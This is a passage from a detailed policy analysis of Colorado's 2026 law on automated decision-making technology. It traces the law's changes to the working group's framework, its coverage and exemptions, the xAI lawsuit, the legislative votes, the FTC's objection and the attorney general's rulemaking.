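### Changes in the signed law

Legislators kept the framework's sequence but altered several steps.

| Step | Framework | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | When the deployer uses the ADMT | Before the deployer uses it |
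| Details of the software and data, on request | As far as the deployer reasonably knows them or the developer provides them | As far as the developer provides them under the act |
| Correction of personal data | After any consequential decision | Only after an adverse outcome, but free of some Privacy Act exceptions |
| Human review, if commercially reasonable | The person "may request" it | The deployer "shall provide" an opportunity for it on request |
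| Rules the attorney general must write | On the 30-day description | On the 30-day description, correction and human review |

The new wording on correction helps Dana because the Colorado General Assembly set aside the Privacy Act's exclusion of job applicants for this purpose. According to Rice, Rodriguez clarified that companies exempt from the Privacy Act must still offer corrections if the AI law covers them. Correction was one of his two core values, so it makes sense that he strengthened this part of the framework.

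The earlier notice may change less than it seems to, because a posted link still satisfies the requirement. *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, a summary by the employment law firm Littler, notes that the act specifies little about what the notice must contain.

The change to the details available on request could hurt some people. A bank that builds a scoring system solely for its own use is not a developer under the law, and no outside developer sends it documents. Read literally, the law might not require the bank to tell a refused customer which types of data it used, even though the bank knows. Legislators probably did not intend this, and the attorney general could address it in the rules.

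### What the group left to the attorney general

The framework required the attorney general to adopt rules on the 30-day description by 31 December 2026, one day before the law was due to take effect. The rules could specify what the disclosures must contain, set standards for describing the software's role, give examples for different sectors and explain how the disclosures fit with federal law. Delegating this work made sense because a useful explanation for rejecting a rental application differs from one for rejecting a loan application.

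That reason does not apply as well to "commercially reasonable". The framework allowed the attorney general to adopt rules on human review but did not require any, so companies might have had to interpret the phrase themselves until the attorney general challenged one of them. Legislators addressed this by requiring the attorney general to adopt the rules by 1 January 2027.

The group settled part of the dispute. People would take their objections to the company that made the decision, as consumer groups wanted, and the company could consider cost, as businesses wanted. But the members did not settle how much of an explanation a rejected person should get or how much expense a company should bear to reconsider. Each side could vote for the framework hoping that the attorney general would later agree with its position. The question of explanations came up again within five months, when the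 Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed rules that would make companies disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision, much as the 2024 law had done.

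## The dispute over which tools and organisations are covered

The working group's members had to agree which tools and organisations the duties of notice, explanation and review would cover. Dana had rights under both laws because her employer's scoring software met both sets of definitions. A hospital patient would have had no right under the framework to a review of a treatment decision, however much software had influenced it.

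### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

The 2024 law defined an AI system as any machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It classed a system as high-risk if the system made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The law counted any AI-generated content about a person as a substantial factor if someone used it as a basis for the decision.

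The AI Policy Working Group's framework replaced the term "AI system" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), defined as any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to generate output that helps someone "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The framework's main duties apply only if the ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision. The ADMT's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

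The group widened the definition of the technology but narrowed the test of its influence. Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) does not have to infer anything, so a company cannot avoid the framework by arguing that its software is too simple to be AI. However, the software must now affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 law it only had to be capable of doing so.

| Tool | 2024 law | Framework |
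|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants for an employer who interviews only the top 20 | Covered | Covered |
| A program that gives loan applicants fixed points for income and payment history | Arguably not covered, because it applies rules that people wrote and infers nothing | Covered if the score affects the lender's decision |
| An AI assistant that summarises rental applications for a landlord, who then chooses a tenant | Probably covered, because the landlord uses the summaries as a basis for the decision | Not covered if it only summarises and does not score or recommend anyone |

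The new test is harder to apply in advance. A loan officer may look at a credit score but approve or refuse the loan for other reasons, in which case the score arguably did not affect the outcome. When the customer applies, the lender has to decide whether to give notice without knowing whether the score will affect the decision. Cautious lenders will therefore notify everyone, but others can skip the notice and say afterwards that the officer did not rely on the score. The framework allowed the attorney general to clarify the test with examples and presumptions, and companies and advocates argued over the test again in the 2026 rulemaking.

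In December 2024, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2024), a software industry group, proposed limiting "high-risk" to systems specifically designed, or substantially modified, to make consequential decisions. Under that definition, an employer who used a general-purpose tool to choose staff would probably have been outside the law. The framework's basic test instead depends on how the deployer uses the tool, although the developer's intentions matter for some exclusions.

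The group also trimmed the list of consequential decisions by removing legal services and limiting housing to the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado. It tied employment to the definitions of employer and employee in the state's labour statutes, and the 2026 law refers to work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". A delivery driver who is genuinely an independent contractor therefore seems to have no right to an explanation if an app's software rejects their application.

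### Spell-checkers, spreadsheets and chatbots

The 2024 law listed 18 technologies, including calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and some chatbots, that were not high-risk "unless" they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. A system that did neither was not high-risk anyway, so the list exempted nothing. The Colorado Technology Association exaggerated when it complained that the law could apply to all software, but the list gave companies little reassurance.

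The framework's exclusions have more effect. The main ones are:

- basic tools such as spell-checkers, calculators, databases, firewalls and web hosting
- spreadsheets, if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning, foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) or large language models
- tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review
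- chatbots, if they are not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended for use in consequential decisions, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits generating content for such decisions
- low-stakes or routine decisions, such as scheduling, classroom personalisation and customer service triage, if they do not materially affect a person's access to a covered service, their eligibility for it or its price

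Axios reported that the draft excluded large language models such as ChatGPT, as did Coltrain and Klamann. That is true of most everyday uses, but an employer could paste 50 résumés into a chatbot and ask which five people to interview. The framework did not specify whose intentions mattered, so the employer could have argued that the chatbot's maker never intended this use. The Colorado General Assembly changed the wording to "intended by a person", which seems to include the employer.

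The employer would then have to notify the applicants. It might struggle to explain the chatbot's role, because a maker that had not marketed, configured or licensed the product for hiring would not have to supply documentation.

The exclusion for summaries leaves a gap. If an AI assistant's summary of a rental application omits the guarantor and the landlord rejects the applicant, the omission may have determined the outcome even though the software produced no score or recommendation. The applicant would get no notice under the framework.

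The condition on routine decisions is circular in much the same way as the 2024 list, since a company must judge a decision's effects before it can call the decision routine. In a letter to the Senate committee, ATA Action (2026), which lobbies for telehealth companies, pointed out that the timing of an appointment can affect a patient's access to care. The text partly resolves this, since software that makes one patient wait three months longer than another for an urgent scan is probably not doing "routine scheduling". A medical practice covered by the law would still have to work out which scheduling decisions count as routine.

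The exclusions for advertising, marketing, search and content moderation have no such condition. An employer could use software to show a job advertisement only to people under 40 without having to notify anyone, though existing anti-discrimination law might still prohibit this.

The framework also excluded fraud prevention, which answered the bankers' complaint about blocked card payments. It still covered facial recognition, unless the sole purpose was to confirm that someone was who they claimed to be. In the 2026 law, that limit on facial recognition appears only in the clause on economic sanctions. A bank that refuses customers because their faces match a list of suspected fraudsters could now argue that the fraud exclusion applies. Legislators may have made this change by accident when they split one long clause into three.

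### Organisations with special terms

The framework also changed which organisations received special treatment.

| Organisation | 2024 law | Framework | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Exempt from some duties, on conditions | No special terms | No special terms |
| Banks | Treated as compliant if examined under equally strict AI guidance | No general exemption | No general exemption |
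| Schools | No special terms | Can use existing student-record procedures | Same |
| Insurers | Treated as compliant if subject to the state's insurance algorithm law | Same, but only for insurance business | Same as the framework |
| Hospitals and other organisations under federal health privacy law | Exempt for certain recommendations that were not high-risk | Exempt, except for employment decisions and some disclosures | Similar, but providers must operate from a location in Colorado |

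The working group avoided the old dispute over the small-business threshold by dropping the risk programmes and impact assessments that small businesses had been exempt from. A company with ten employees has the same notice duties as a large one, but the 2024 law would also have required it to give notices.

### Schools and student records

The group addressed Roger Gose's concerns about smaller school districts by letting schools meet their duties through the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law that allows parents and eligible students to inspect education records and ask for corrections. It did not exempt the smaller districts.

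A district can give its notices through the channels it already uses for FERPA. It can handle corrections and requests for reconsideration through its existing record procedures and any complaint or appeal process, as long as families have a reasonable way to ask for both. Gose told The Gazette that districts would be able to follow FERPA "instead of coming up with an extra process", and that most of what they do would no longer require much paperwork.

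This was a sensible compromise for a district that already has staff to answer parents' requests. It works less well when a pupil's records are accurate but the software's prediction is wrong. Suppose software wrongly predicts from a pupil's correct grades that she will fail advanced mathematics, and the school refuses her a place. Her parents need someone to reconsider the prediction, so the requirement to offer reconsideration matters more to them than FERPA's right of correction.

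The special terms apply only to decisions about education. A district that uses software to choose teachers has the same duties as any other employer. University admissions are a harder case, because a rejected applicant may have no student record at the university to inspect.

### What hospitals and insurers won

One of the late issues that delayed the final vote was whether to exempt hospitals and insurers completely. Hospital leaders took part in the working group and "secured exemptions" for organisations covered by federal health privacy law, according to the Colorado Hospital Association's *Legislative Session Recap* (2026). It is less clear who argued for insurers, since none of the group's known members represents one.

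No one has publicly identified the members who resisted a full exemption. They may have included labour and consumer groups, which had the most reason to insist on limits to the exemptions, because those limits protect patients who cannot afford their bills, as well as employees. One of those groups, Adam Fox's Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, had already called in *New Report Urges Guardrails and Oversight of AI Use* for insurers to be held accountable for how they govern and monitor AI and for its effects.

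#### Hospitals

The framework exempted organisations covered by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which include most hospitals, along with contractors serving them, but it made three exceptions. Decisions about employment remained fully covered. Organisations had to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which could be part of their other paperwork. Hospitals that used ADMT to decide who qualified for financial assistance had to explain the software's role, the types of information they had relied on, and how to request a correction or, where applicable, a human review.

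This was far more generous than the exemption in the 2024 law, which covered HIPAA organisations only for AI recommendations that were not high-risk and that needed a health-care provider to carry them out. Most of that law's duties did not apply to low-risk systems anyway.

The protection for poorer patients is limited because a hospital can provide the required information in a general disclosure, such as a leaflet, before it makes any decision. That disclosure can describe the software and the types of data it uses without explaining why the hospital refused a particular patient a discount.

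Legislators narrowed the exemption in some ways and widened it in others. The framework had also mentioned organisations subject to the Health Care Availability Act, Colorado's medical malpractice law. Those organisations might have included cash-only clinics. The 2026 law left out this whole group and limited the exemption to providers operating from a location in Colorado, but it added an exemption for medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees.

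ATA Action objected that two doctors at the same telehealth company could face different rules because one worked from another state, even if both held the same Colorado licence and treated the same Colorado patients. It asked legislators to exempt all health-care providers, but they declined.

#### Insurers

Insurers gained less than might be expected from the late argument over them, because the 2024 law had already treated them as fully compliant if they were subject to SB 21-169, Colorado's 2021 insurance algorithm law. SB 21-169 prohibits unfair discrimination through algorithms, predictive models and outside consumer data.

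The working group kept this arrangement for "the practice of insurance", including pricing and claims, but made insurers follow the new rules when they hire or manage staff. It also dropped the 2024 law's express protection for developers whose systems insurers use. An insurer that does not qualify for the exemption must give customers the explanation the framework requires after an adverse decision.

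### Relying on other laws

Hospitals argued that they already had enough rules. The Colorado Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence* overview calls the 2024 law's definitions vague and its scope sweeping, and cites existing laws on privacy, discrimination and standards of care. A second set of notices would take staff time, and a patient with a complaint about treatment may be better served by a medical regulator than by the attorney general's consumer lawyers.

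The weakness in this argument is that a sector may have strict rules that don't cover automated consequential decisions. HIPAA governs the privacy of health information, and ATA Action told legislators that HIPAA has no specific provisions on such decisions. The group was arguing that clinics outside HIPAA deserved the same exemption, but its point is equally a reason not to use HIPAA to decide who is exempt.

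Insurance law addresses algorithms directly, so the case for relying on it is stronger. But the framework and the 2026 law allow, but do not require, the insurance commissioner to adopt rules on notices to customers. If the existing rules do not require an insurer to reveal that an algorithm raised someone's premium, that person must wait for the commissioner to adopt a rule that does.

Legislators closed part of this gap with a separate bill, HB 26-1139. The Senate committee that heard SB 26-189 on 5 May took up HB 26-1139 later that afternoon, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1139* (2026). The version that passed bars insurers from denying or delaying coverage on grounds of medical necessity solely because of an AI system's output, according to the Colorado Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026). A qualified health professional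 must independently review and approve the decision.

This protects those patients better than the framework's right to human review does, because the review comes before the refusal and happens even if the patient doesn't ask for it or the cost isn't commercially reasonable. It does not help someone whose premium an algorithm has raised, or a patient whose hospital used software to choose a treatment.

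## What the unanimous vote meant and whether the agreement held

By Tuesday 17 March 2026 the members had settled enough of the four disputes for Polis to announce a "unanimous agreement on AI policy". He said he looked forward to supporting the framework as legislation advanced. However, Coltrain and Klamann reported that the working group had adopted the framework and that nearly every member had also voted for "targeted revisions" to it.

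### What the members voted for

Members could vote yes to the text as it stood or to the text with targeted revisions. The group may have offered other options, such as abstaining, but it does not seem to have published the ballot or a tally. Adam Burrows, the venture capitalist, said he was one of the few who accepted the text as it stood. If "few" meant three or four people in a group of 18 or 19, about 15 members wanted changes.

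The unanimous vote may have included conditional support. Coltrain and Klamann reported that the Colorado Technology Association voted yes "with an eye toward changes", which suggests it hoped for changes. KUNC reported that the association voted to move the framework forward "based on" targeted revisions, which suggests its support depended on them. If so, the association could have turned against a bill that left its revisions out.

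Titone, the co-sponsor of the 2024 law, told KUNC that "there were many caveats to their 'yes' votes". She said the framework was a meaningful step forward only if the bill could stay on course, and she doubted it could pass the legislature without significant changes.

The published text, the AI Policy Working Group's *Proposed Bill* (2026), does not identify the caveats. It lists no requested revisions, records no dissent and marks no disputed wording. It does look unfinished, though. It excludes spreadsheets in two places, states twice that it creates no new private right of action, and leaves the revisor of statutes, who edits the state's laws, to renumber and reorganise the sections. Some members may have wanted little more than a cleaner draft. But Coltrain and Klamann warned that the requests might "rankle" other members, so some requests were probably for changes of substance.

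"Unanimous agreement" therefore accurately describes the decision to send the framework to the legislature, but overstates how much the members agreed on its wording. The working group still got much further than the 2024 task force, which had ended with a list of disagreements. Every voting member of the working group accepted a complete bill as the basis for further talks.

The members' statements that day suggested those talks could be difficult. Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, wanted to keep discussing how to protect consumers while letting innovation thrive. Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project said her side would make sure the framework stayed "centered on consumers". Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce hoped the framework would change as little as possible. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU said it would be "interesting to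 see how the task force can stick together".

### The xAI lawsuit

The framework took 45 days to become a bill. With two weeks of the session left, nobody had introduced one, and lawmakers were still negotiating the details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). By then the 2024 law was also being challenged in court.

On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Weiser in federal court to stop him from enforcing the 2024 law against it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims under the US Constitution, covering free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the law would force developers to abandon the objective pursuit of truth and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also argued that the state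 had written discrimination into the law by exempting uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" from the definition of algorithmic discrimination.

The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that a company liable for unequal results would adjust its AI system to equalize them, which would require considering people's demographic group. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, accused Colorado of trying to "coerce our nation’s technological innovators into producing harmful products", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The law firm thought the lawsuit might prompt legislators to amend the law or delay it again.

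xAI sued 23 days after the group released the framework, so the lawsuit could not have influenced the members' vote. It did give legislators another reason to pass the bill. The framework had already dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments and the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which were the main targets of the lawsuit. By replacing the 2024 law, legislators could spare the state from having to defend them.

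But the case also relieved some of the pressure to act. On 27 April a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, approved a pause that the parties had requested. Under his order:

- Weiser may not investigate or bring a case over violations of the 2024 law, or of any law that replaced or amended it in the 2026 session, if they occur before a cut-off date.
- The cut-off is 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues.
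- xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

The Gazette described this as a 14-day stay, but the pause lasts far longer than that.

Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, so the order removed most of the immediate threat of the law taking effect on 30 June. A business group that had voted for the framework only to avoid the 2024 law could then have let the bill die at little short-term risk. None of the known business members did so. Their continued support is some of the better evidence that they meant their votes, although they may also have worried that the pause would end and leave the 2024 law in force.

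### From bill to law in thirteen days

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, twelve days before the legislature was due to adjourn. Representatives Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon sponsored it in the House. Rodriguez told The Gazette that the bill was "98%" based on the group's proposal, with revisions to make it easier to understand. That figure was only an impression, but it was fair for the bill's structure. Some of the changes mattered, especially the shorter and temporary right to cure.

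The Senate's business committee heard the bill on 5 May. The Colorado General Assembly's record lists 23 witnesses, none of whom opposed it. Twelve supported the bill, ten asked for amendments, and the working group's facilitator, Berrick Abramson, was neutral. The table compares the known members' votes in March with their positions in May.

| Member or organisation | Vote in March | Position in May |
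|---|---|---|
| Adam Burrows, Range Ventures | Yes, as it stood | Not listed as a witness; comfortable with the bill except for the right to cure |
| Colorado Technology Association | Yes, with targeted revisions | Support |
| Loren Furman, Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Yes, terms not reported | Amend |
| Roger Gose, Colorado Association of School Executives | Yes, terms not reported | Support |
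| Adam Fox, Colorado Consumer Health Initiative | Yes, terms not reported | Support |
| Marissa Molina, Community Economic Defense Project | Yes, terms not reported | Support |
| Anaya Robinson, ACLU of Colorado | Yes, terms not reported | Support |

The technology association had moved from qualified to unqualified support. Either the bill included enough of its revisions or the association had decided not to press for the rest. Furman's request for amendments was mild. She told the committee that "we found the balance" between the interests of businesses and consumers, and she told The Gazette that lawmakers had largely respected the group's consensus. Neither the hearing record nor the press coverage includes the changes she wanted.

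Ten witnesses asked for amendments, and Furman was the only one known to be a working group member. The others included Consumer Reports, labour and research organisations, and a trade group for the consumer data industry. The Sum & Substance reported that Andrew Wood of TechNet, the technology trade group, also wanted changes, although the official record does not list him. He feared that companies would have to reveal proprietary information, and he asked legislators to limit the explanation after an adverse decision to the categories of information used, leaving out its sources and types.

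People who had negotiated the text therefore mostly defended it, while others asked for more. Abramson told the committee that "every substantive element of this framework represents a significant compromise". According to the law firm Reed Smith's (2026) summary of the hearing, supporters warned that significant amendments would undermine the group's work. This argument let members resist changes from both directions without defending each clause on its merits.

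The Colorado AFL-CIO is the hardest case to classify. It is uncertain whether the federation had a seat on the working group. If it did, its request that legislators delete the right to cure from the bill was the clearest break with the compromise by any member, though it did not ask them to reject the bill.

The votes, recorded in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), were lopsided throughout.

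| Date | Body | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee | 5–0 |
| 6 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| 7 May | Senate | 34–1 |
| 8 May | House Judiciary Committee | 11–0 |
| 8 May | House Appropriations Committee | 10–1 |
| 9 May | House | 57–6 |
| 12 May | Senate, on the version the House had amended | 34–1 |

Legislators adopted six amendments to the bill, and none broke up the coalition. Polis signed the bill on 14 May. The 2024 law had passed by much narrower margins.

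Legislators probably liked the bill less than the margins suggest. They had less than two weeks to consider it, and if it failed they would have had to postpone the 2024 law again or let it take effect in the middle of a federal lawsuit. Rodriguez sponsored the bill even though he was unhappy with the result. The working group members' conduct is better evidence about the agreement than the final count. In August 2025 a reported deal had collapsed overnight. This one survived a federal lawsuit, several amendments and six weeks without a bill, and no known member turned against it.

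### A federal objection to the new law

The new law did not satisfy the Trump administration. In early July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on AI and accuracy. The FTC acknowledged Colorado's changes but found that "the new version poses many of the same concerns", according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). It suggested that Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, might preempt (override) the state law.

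The FTC objected to the liability provisions, the subject of the group's hardest dispute. It reasoned that developers who fear discrimination claims will feel pressure to alter their systems' outputs, and that doing so could itself violate Section 5. Arnold & Porter advised developers to be ready to show that they have disclosed any changes to outputs and have legitimate reasons for them.

The objection is weaker against the 2026 law than against the 2024 law it replaced. The new law creates no separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and its liability section divides fault for discrimination that other state laws already prohibit. A developer worried about those claims would have much the same worry if legislators had repealed the 2024 law without replacing it. The statement was only a proposal, open for comment until 31 July. Still, an agreement among Coloradans could not bind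 federal agencies, and a successful challenge could remove terms that members had made concessions to get.

### The argument over the rules

The group left some of its hardest questions to the attorney general, and legislators added others. The disagreements therefore moved to his office, which had to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page sets out the timetable. The office took informal comments until 13 July and filed draft rules on 11 August, together with rules for a separate law on chatbots. It promised a revised draft by 23 September, ahead of a public hearing on 26 October. The revised draft is dated 6 October, which left interested groups less than three weeks to study it.

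The August draft went into far more detail than the law. Byte Back (2026) reported that the draft extended duties to "midstream" developers, companies between the original developer and the deployer, and specified what human review required. The law firm Fisher Phillips' guide for employers, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, reports that the draft also included a request for the public to choose between two tests for when the law covers a tool.

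#### Business objections

The October draft adopted one of those tests. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the choice but objected to an accompanying presumption. The draft presumes that software materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision was consistent with it. If a loan officer reads a recommendation to refuse an applicant and then refuses her, the lender has to treat the software as covered unless it can show that the software didn't materially influence the decision. It could do so with evidence that the officer had independently reviewed substantial other information.

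Crenshaw argued that this rule treats correlation as causation. A trained officer and an accurate program will often agree, and the presumption applies even if the officer would have reached the same decision alone. That is true, but someone has to prove what influenced the officer, and only the lender has the evidence. The drawback is that careful lenders will have to keep records of their officers' reasoning.

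The test matters more in Colorado than it would in California, whose rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, while Colorado's law can cover tools that only assist it. Colorado's law is broader on this point, even though Polis had told the working group that the state should not "go it alone".

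Crenshaw's other objections concerned what companies would have to reveal:

- **Sources of data.** Deployers would have to name the data brokers, courts, schools, employers and other sources behind a decision. The Chamber wanted them to name only categories, such as "public records".
- **Scores.** People could obtain their final score or ranking on request. The Chamber said this could expose proprietary models and help fraudsters work out how to beat them.
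- **Data held by others.** If a deployer did not hold the relevant data, it would have 15 days to list every third party that did. The Chamber wanted 45 days and a duty to name only the deployer's direct supplier.

Crenshaw argued that the act's phrase "types, categories, and sources" does not require companies to name their sources, and that listing categories would be pointless if they had to name every source. But the act lists sources separately from categories, and legislators kept the word "sources" after TechNet asked them in May to remove it, which makes it harder to argue that the word adds nothing. The Chamber's practical argument is stronger, since a small employer may not know where its vendor's data broker got a record.

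The rule on scores would have helped Dana, the hypothetical job applicant whose software score was too low because of a misread résumé. She could have learned that her score was 41 and might then have suspected a mistake. She still could not have demanded a correction to the score itself, because the draft kept the framework's exclusion for scores.

Crenshaw also asked for the rules to apply no earlier than twelve months after publication, or at least for a grace period or staged deadlines. Technology, banking and other business groups made similar complaints at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, and warned that the rules might conflict with existing laws. The complaint about timing is reasonable, because companies may see the final text only weeks or days before they have to follow it. But the legislature set the start date in the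 act, so the attorney general can postpone the details in his rules more easily than the duties themselves.

#### Consumer groups' objections

Consumer groups said at the same hearing that the draft was too weak. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, calling the proposed rules a positive step but pointing to provisions that deployers could use to evade their responsibilities. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified that under much of the draft, companies using these systems could still escape blame for the harm they cause.

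The US Chamber, EPIC and EPIC's two partners are national organisations with no known seats on the working group. The members had agreed on broad phrases such as "materially influences", but their agreement did not commit them or anyone else to a particular reading of those phrases. Each member could still lobby for the reading they had hoped for when they voted.

#### No final rules and no injunction request

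As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have published final rules. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the law to take effect on 1 January.

The lawsuit has made little progress because its timetable depends on when the state adopts its rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on 16 November, shows no request for an injunction and no entries since a lawyer withdrew in early October. If the state adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January 2027 to request an injunction, and the court will then need time to rule.

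Companies will therefore have duties under the 2026 law before anyone can enforce them. If the court rules on 1 April 2027 and the April 2026 order stays in place, the attorney general can never pursue an employer for failing to notify applicants in February, because the order covers every violation up to 15 April. The order does not stop applicants from suing under existing anti-discrimination law.
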